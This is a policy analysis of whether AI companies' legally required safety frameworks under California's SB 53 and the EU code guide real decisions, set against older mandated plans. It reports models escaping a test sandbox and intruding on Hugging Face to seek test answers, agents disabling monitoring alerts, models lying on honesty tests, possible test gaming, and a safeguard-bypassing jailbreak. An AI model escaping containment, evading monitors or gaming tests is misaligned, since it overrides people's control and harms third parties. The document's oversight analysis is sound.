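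The safety case never guided decisions about the aircraft, even at the start, whereas the system around it deteriorated over time. Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry for shifting managers' attention from safety to budgets and deadlines. A company, a customer and an adviser were all involved, so each could assume that one of the others had checked the work, and their three signatures gave people more confidence than a single careful review would have.

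The safety case was also hard to use. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for being long, obscure and written by outside consultants without enough help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Many ended up as "shelf-ware". *The Nimrod Review* recommended shorter ones that the operators could write and understand themselves, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risks instead of trying to prove that there weren't any.

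The Nimrod and Gulf cases show how a company's plan can become worthless, but not how often this happens. They are well documented because people died and investigators demanded the files, whereas nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case leads an engineer to replace a pipe. Bennear's study and the reviews of living wills are better evidence of how often plans become worthless, because they covered companies that hadn't had a disaster.

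### How profit, liability and secrecy change the incentives

Companies may take required plans at least as seriously as public bodies do. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities under American clean-air and drinking-water laws, and found that the public ones broke the law more often and were less likely to be penalised. One reason may be that regulators are reluctant to fine a city's water department, because the people the law is meant to protect would end up paying.

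A regulator can use a company's desire for profit to make it plan properly. Wells Fargo wanted to expand, so a ban on certain kinds of expansion gave it a strong reason to fix its plan. Following a plan can also be profitable, as when it saves a chemical plant money on solvents. But the desire for profit becomes an obstacle when a precaution is expensive and rivals can skip it. A company that spends an extra $100 million on safety must charge more or earn less than a competitor that writes a similar plan and ignores it. Cities don't face this pressure when they rezone land for flats, because a neighbouring city that hasn't rezoned won't put them out of business.

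Liability can also make plans better or worse. BP paid more than $60 billion for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, far more than good preparation would have cost. Managers who take that risk seriously will want a plan that works. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds that amount. Liability can also discourage candour. If engineers write that a valve has a 2 percent chance of failing each year and the company decides not to replace it, a lawyer for the victims may later read that sentence to a jury. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that the engineers write something vaguer or nothing at all. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem with environmental audits, where regulators had to reassure companies that they would generally not use the documents against them. Officials also fear embarrassment and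 lawsuits, but they rarely face a claim that could bankrupt their employer.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell which plans are good. Public agencies keep secrets too, especially about defence, but legislators' auditors can usually read their files, and many of their plans are public. Companies have legitimate reasons to hide more. A detailed chemical plan could reveal a manufacturing process to a competitor, and a full living will could show traders which parts of a bank are weakest. American banks therefore publish one section of their living wills and give the rest only to regulators.

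A confidential plan can still have substance, as the living wills show, but only if the people allowed to read it understand it and have the power to reject it. Companies know most about the hazards an inspector is least likely to notice. This is the main reason to let them write their own plans, but it also makes it easy for them to leave something out.

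## The first legally required AI frameworks as documents

BAE Systems wrote a safety case that never guided a decision about the Nimrod, and nobody outside noticed until an aircraft caught fire. Anyone checking an AI framework for the same failure first needs to know whether it is a working document, which staff use to decide whether to release a model, or only a compliance document, written to satisfy the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legally required framework and a separate voluntary policy, while Meta and xAI each seem to rely on a single text.

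### Separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risk of a model sabotaging people's work or escaping their control. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, which it says has informed its decisions about developing and releasing models. When it announced the new framework, Anthropic wrote that the older policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

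OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which document had served as its Californian framework until then. OpenAI (2026) said its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that policy to the company's legal obligations.

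By the companies' own accounts, the legal documents mostly restate decisions made under other policies. OpenAI refers readers of its legal document to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. Its legal department oversees updates to the legal document, although safety staff can propose them. The legal document sorts models into three tiers of capability for most risks, while the Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", according to a summary by the software vendor Future AGI.

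There are good reasons for a company to keep its own safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. If a model gave expert help with a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, SB 53 would count that as a catastrophe, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for far larger harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The EU code also includes large-scale manipulation, which is not on SB 53's list. A single document would need several definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI also points out that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the laws, so it could cover a dangerous model that the laws leave out.

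A voluntary policy can also be more ambitious than a legally required one. A company that breaks its Californian framework breaks the law, so its lawyers will want to leave out any promise it might miss. The company can make that promise in a separate policy, but the attorney general can't directly enforce it there. If OpenAI ignored a safeguard that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, the state would probably have to argue that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is harder to prove than a breach of the Californian framework.

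Decoupling requires a gap between a company's documents and its practice, so having two documents is not in itself decoupling. OpenAI's legal document may accurately summarize what the company does under the Preparedness Framework, in which case it changes no decisions about models. The laws have at least widened what OpenAI writes about. Its legal document has a category for harmful manipulation, which isn't among the risks that Future AGI lists for the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no tiers for it in the public text, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

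### Single documents at Meta and xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, last updated its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) opens with a statement that it complies with the act, and quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk in full. Meta announced its own update in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), on 8 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces an earlier Frontier AI Framework and names the people in charge. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a level of risk, and one of them can demand more tests or approve its release.

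Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full framework in July 2026. Mistral has signed the EU code, but the code may not require it to publish even a summary.

A company with a single document can't keep a weaker one for regulators, but its staff may still ignore the one it has. xAI's framework shows signs of haste. A footnote and a page number, apparently from an earlier edition, interrupt a sentence about laboratory protocols, and a paragraph about Grok's training data appears twice. In its longer and more polished document, OpenAI promises incident response "27/7/365". These slips, like the walruses in the Gulf oil-spill plans, suggest that nobody read the final text closely, but they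 would do no harm in an emergency.

### Which promises could a company break?

The table applies the breach test to passages from three frameworks.

| Company | Commitment | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | A changed framework and no changelog on day 31 |
| OpenAI | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | No assessment on file after a year |
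| OpenAI | Apply "appropriate safety mitigations" | Almost nothing |
| xAI | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | A test log showing 1 in 20 or more |
| xAI | Lie less than half the time on a public honesty test | A repeat of the test by an outsider |
| xAI | In an emergency, "may" shut a system down | Nothing |
| Meta | Publish a report with each new frontier model | A release with no report |
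| Meta | Run "relevant evaluations" | Almost nothing |

OpenAI sets itself three regular deadlines: the two in the table, and a decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models. All three concern paperwork and come from the laws. The framework's security section is also fairly easy to check, because an inspector could find out whether the company encrypts its model weights or has kept its security certificates. The release decision is much harder to check, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment", and it "may" ask outside experts for their views. The word "appropriate" occurs 14 times in the document, about half of them in phrases that limit a commitment, such as "where appropriate" or "as appropriate".

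xAI gives actual numbers, which makes its framework more checkable than OpenAI's on this point. But the numbers are lenient. The honesty test measures how often a model lies under pressure, and a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass. xAI also allows that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark shows, so it could miss one of its own thresholds and still defend the release.

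The framework is vaguest about emergencies. It lists four steps xAI "may" take if it learns of an imminent threat, without committing to any of them: telling the authorities, cutting off users, shutting the system down and reviewing what went wrong. In some of these cases, telling the authorities is mandatory, because SB 53 requires xAI to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death.

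Meta says it has no fixed set of tests because the science of evaluating models is young. This justifies some vagueness, since a test that was demanding in January may be too easy by June, and a company that had promised to use it would have to waste time on it or amend its framework. But a company could name a test and publish its reasons if it later replaced it, so outsiders would know what it had promised in the meantime. Meta's vagueness about timing is harder to excuse, since it promises its reports "in a timely manner" while SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release.

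### Wording from the statute and the EU code

Much of the shared wording in these frameworks comes from the laws. OpenAI's definition of severe harm follows SB 53's phrase about the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of models. Its description of lost control includes the statute's list of crimes that a model might commit by itself: murder, assault, extortion and theft. Its definitions of cyber and weapons risks follow the EU code. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compliance framework promises to publish reasons for changes within 30 days, in almost exactly the statute's words.

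Copied definitions do little harm, because they set the question each company has to answer. Copied duties are less useful, because a company that promises to publish changes within 30 days, as the law already requires, adds no commitment of its own. The coastal plans in North Carolina likewise added no commitments when they endorsed the state's minimum rules.

A statutory phrase can hide an omission. xAI's framework has two sentences on the standards and "industry-consensus best practices" that *SB 53* lists. They name an American standard, an international one and an industry group. A reviewer with a checklist would find all three but learn little about what xAI does differently because of them.

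OpenAI's wording on internal use may leave a more important gap. The statute, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), requires a company to manage catastrophic risk from its use of its own models, "including" the risk of a model circumventing oversight. In its statement of scope, OpenAI says its processes apply to models in internal use "in some cases", and only for the risk of circumventing oversight. Read literally, that would exclude the risk of an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI may deal with that risk under its security rules or its Preparedness Framework, but the legal document doesn't clearly commit it to do so.

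Companies can also start from a template. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the point of view of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, so any company may copy it without credit. METR released new versions in August and November. The November version has a key that distinguishes text derived from the EU code, text derived from SB 53 and text that METR added. It also has gaps for the developer to fill in with details such as its reasons for testing at particular points in training.

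In a warning attached to the November version, METR says it does not believe the example is "state-of-the-art" or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if the laws did not exist. Signatories of the EU code must adopt a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the template unchanged would be relying on a text that METR itself thought fell short of the code.

Even so, parts of the template are more specific than the real frameworks. In the August version, a model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI defines its highest tier for cyberattacks as finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, but does not say how many. An outsider with the test results could tell whether a model had crossed METR's threshold, though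 the threshold may be too high or too low and the developer could still choose easy or hard challenges.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The frameworks were vague before any law required them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18.

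The study found several gaps in nearly all the frameworks:

- Hardly any company described how it would look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying what they would measure.
- Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control, rather than protections they would apply.
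- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive responsible for risk.

The low scores are unsurprising, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. Stelling and her colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent. A company with the median score could therefore triple its score by copying commitments its competitors had already made.

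The scores measure how much a company has written down, not whether its promises are good or whether it keeps them. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also disclose that SaferAI, where they work, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

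They scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its new compliance framework because the policy was "more comprehensive". This supports the view that the compliance framework was the thinner document, at least in December 2025.

The Future of Life Institute published a broader assessment in July 2026. In its section on frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- despite having no published framework, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, has said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But a panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists gave the grades.

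The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The panel wanted OpenAI, for example, to remove its leaders' power to override its own safety advisers. Stelling and her colleagues had found much the same faults before SB 53 took effect. The two assessments used different scales, so comparing them can't show whether the frameworks improved slightly in between, but the law doesn't seem to have fixed the main weaknesses in its first six months.

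### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the largest change so far to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions defined capability levels and the protections the company had to have in place before its models reached each one. If it couldn't provide them, it was supposed to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the new version dropped the commitment to pause and divided the old promises into two groups. Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its competitors do, including the ones it already has against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

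Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused alone, it would fall behind and less careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic also added two documents. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security and research. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will publicly grade itself.

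Critics say Anthropic weakened its promises just as they were about to matter. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse its revision. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, had worried in March that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. The reviewers' finding is consistent with that worry, but the other companies faced the same competition and may have changed their policies anyway.

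Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision fairly favourably, after a negative first reaction. They argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. As Coglianese and Lazer's calculation predicts, the policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger enormous costs.

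Both sides accept that the text is weaker. They disagree about whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which nobody can now observe. There is some evidence that the old promises affected decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, emphasised how much work the company did under the old policy to build its current protections, and Anthropic still counts this pressure to act as one of the policy's successes. Giving up similar promises for more dangerous models therefore removes a useful pressure, unless those promises were impossible to keep. Karnofsky claims that the highest standard of security is currently impossible.

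The revision also changed which violations an outsider could catch. Anthropic would now clearly break its policy if it failed to publish a Risk Report on time, but releasing a model that was too dangerous would be much less likely to count as a violation. A good Risk Report could still put pressure on the company, which might have to admit publicly that a risk was unacceptably high. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

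### Changes that companies don't announce

Anthropic explained its revision at length, although SB 53 requires developers to justify changes only to their legal frameworks, not to voluntary policies. Companies often explain much less. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and checked whether a reader could have learned what changed from each company's own account of a revision. For 64 percent of the material changes, a reader could not have. The figure falls to 30 percent if vague mentions count as announcements. For example, a company might say that it had "updated" its testing commitments without saying that it had dropped one.

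About three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment. An AI model did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some of the dropped commitments may have been obsolete.

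A company can easily show what changed in its framework by publishing a marked-up copy with every deletion and addition, as Anthropic has done for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Anthropic has been less open with its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that the law requires, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It published a list of the changes but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. SB 53 does not require a company to list every change or keep the old version online.

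## Whether developers kept to their frameworks in 2026

Readers can find a weakened promise by comparing two editions of a framework, but to find a broken one they need to know what the company did. That information comes mostly from the companies themselves, in the reports they publish with new models. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI, because it publishes a lot of detail and because its models broke into another company's systems in July. The main accusations came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

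### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High rating calls for protections against outsiders who might misuse the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as also calling for protections against the model itself, in case it deceives staff or sabotages research while OpenAI uses it in-house. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI released the model without these protections and so may have broken SB 53.

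Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was monitoring its in-house use of the model, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't stop harmful activity as it happened. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which has to show that its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI denied any breach. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these protections only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

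Several outsiders, including Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the campaign group Encode, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case. These people generally want stricter rules, but OpenAI conceded that its text could be read their way. It announced its narrower reading in the document that accompanied the release. If it had meant the narrower rule all along, it could have fixed the wording months earlier, when no product depended on it.

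Whether this could have violated SB 53 depends on which document was OpenAI's legal framework at the time. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If the Preparedness Framework was its legal framework in February, failing to follow it would have been a violation. If not, the state could have asked OpenAI which document was, since the law had required a published framework since 1 January. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

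The High rating did lead to other protections. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check conversations for dangerous hacking requests, and it required people who often made advanced requests to verify their identity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed all three of its warning tests.

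In about ten hours, Britain's AI Security Institute found a single message that got around these protections for 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, if the attacker could try up to 200 times. Testers in OpenAI's own exercises found six complete methods of this kind, and the company decided that they didn't justify delaying the release. It would be hard to call that decision a breach of its framework, because OpenAI also judges whether its protections are good enough.

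### Accusations against Google and xAI

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations.

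A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used an unannounced model for seven days without a report on its risks. Google may well have tested it, so the dispute would mainly be about disclosure. The timing could also matter legally, because SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release.

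The clearest conflict between a promise and a release came before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a public honesty test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The numerical limit made the conflict easy to spot but didn't stop the release. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that lying may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own.

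xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The company may have made the model more honest in order to pass, in which case the limit had some effect. It could also have trained the model to do well on that particular test, and the score alone can't settle which.

A company can avoid such accusations by promising little. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. The number of accusations against each company is therefore a poor guide to which company behaves best.

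### The July intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced to show their full abilities. The models escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

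OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The likely reason is that the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

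It is unclear whether the escape fell under the one incident category that requires no harm, which covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A model can break through a barrier without deceiving anybody. The category also excludes incidents during tests designed to provoke the deception, and it isn't obvious how that exclusion would apply to the July test, which was designed to measure hacking.

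Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto the broader SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI seems to have accepted that SB 53 was too narrow, because in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A company can break its framework without having a reportable incident. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and restricts their access to outside networks by default. The July models did have a sandbox, as OpenAI had promised, but OpenAI had not promised that the sandbox would contain the models.

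OpenAI also wrote that it continuously monitors its environments, but it admitted in August that its monitoring of models' behaviour had not covered every run in which they used tools. It could reply that this statement referred to ordinary network security, or that the framework covers models in internal use only "in some cases". Because of wording like this, the state would probably struggle to prove a breach.

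Critics concentrated on the voluntary Preparedness Framework instead. In it, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, until the company had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought at least one of the July models appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

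Johnston acknowledged that the definition left room for argument. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, and the flaws in the July incident may not have been serious enough to show this. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. This second criterion doesn't depend on how severe the flaws are, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was new enough or whether Hugging Face was well enough protected. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, had been only High. It gave no separate rating for the other, a more capable unreleased model.

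The incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra protections because it couldn't work independently for long periods. The July models reportedly did so for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. They might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI had deliberately weakened some protections for the test, but the February dispute was about protections for models inside the company, where the failure occurred.

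### Decisions that the Critical rating changed

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July incident. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

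More pauses followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

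It is harder to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the July incident and the possible Critical rating, and a company whose models had just attacked another business would have tightened its security anyway. OpenAI paused some research immediately after the incident, before making any finding about Astra.

One change is more closely tied to the rating. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its most capable models with tools. After the finding about Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of that model with tools. OpenAI linked this specific decision to a threshold in its framework, so by its own account the decision passes the counterfactual test. But that framework was the voluntary one, which OpenAI first published in 2023. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company's safety policy can affect its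 decisions, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 did.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. In mid-August, projects that met the new requirements continued, while many others were still waiting to move into more secure environments. The promise to halt may not have required OpenAI to stop everything, because the halt was to last only until the company had "specified" its safeguards and security standards. Taken literally, this wording let OpenAI end the halt once it had written the standards down, even if they were not all in place.

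On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the company's first Critical rating and said that the rating required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra early that month and limited access to its most powerful hacking tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepted that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses defending their systems. Because the restriction makes the product less useful to paying customers, it is more persuasive evidence that OpenAI kept to its framework than a new policy document would be, although OpenAI might have imposed it after July without any framework.

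There is also evidence of delayed releases. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, as testifying at the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Court testimony is better evidence than a company blog post, but the quoted words don't connect either delay to a framework. They mainly show that someone at OpenAI with the authority to delay a model had used that authority.

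### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The second accusation under SB 53 concerned the three risk tiers in OpenAI's new legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6, released in July, or for GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year, and objected particularly to the lack of a published risk assessment for loss of control.

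OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It cited the findings in its system cards and repeated that its approach was based on the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate both models. By OpenAI's account, the legal framework doesn't create a second rating system.

The text gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish "details of these assessments" when it launched a model, but it did not explicitly promise to publish the tiers. But it wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it followed that process, its files should contain a tier for loss of control, and an investigator could ask to see it.

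The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework defines Critical in almost the same words that the legal framework uses for Tier 3, so anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could work out that it was in Tier 3.

Loss of control is a bigger problem, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI did report in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether either model is safe enough.

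The accusation is stronger if it rests on the statute as well as the tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. If it made such an estimate for Astra, it had to publish a summary, and if it made none, it hadn't done what its framework described. OpenAI could argue that its published test results were the summary, and a court would then have to decide how much a summary must contain.

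### The November lawsuits

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July intrusion. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards or monitoring when it knew they were dangerous. It claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

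The complaint also alleges decoupling, though it doesn't use the word. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state claims the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't name the policies. If those policies include the Preparedness Framework, the case could show how far a state can hold a company to a voluntary document by arguing that the company misled people about following it.

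According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. Pusateri did not address the allegation about internal policies in the remarks Boone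 quotes.

The suit's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and its opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, so on its face it isn't an action to enforce that act. But the competition law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice even though the caption doesn't cite the act.

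Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and the state is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines could be small, since the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

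Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the groups are relying on the Unfair Competition Law too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their technology causes. This claim is much broader than an allegation that a company broke its framework, so a developer could lose even if it had followed its framework completely.

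### No known penalties under SB 53

California does not appear to have announced any penalty or finding of a violation under SB 53 by early December 2026. The closest it came to a ruling was its view that OpenAI had no duty to report the July intrusion.

This record doesn't show that companies complied. The attorney general's office doesn't comment on possible investigations, so one may be under way. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute about a framework before a model comes out. The February and September accusations therefore remain unresolved disagreements between a nonprofit and the accused company over how to read the text.

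The state may also know more than the public does. According to Boone, the attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer than the July intrusion to the kind of deception that SB 53 requires developers to report even when nobody is hurt. If OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, the report is confidential, and the public may see it only as part of an anonymized total in 2027.

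## Does the planning record predict what will happen to AI frameworks?

One year of disputes and unresolved lawsuits can't show whether AI frameworks will become compliance rituals. The much longer record of mandated plans does support a prediction, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Mandated plans usually became rituals if nobody with power over their authors read them and a bad plan had no consequences.
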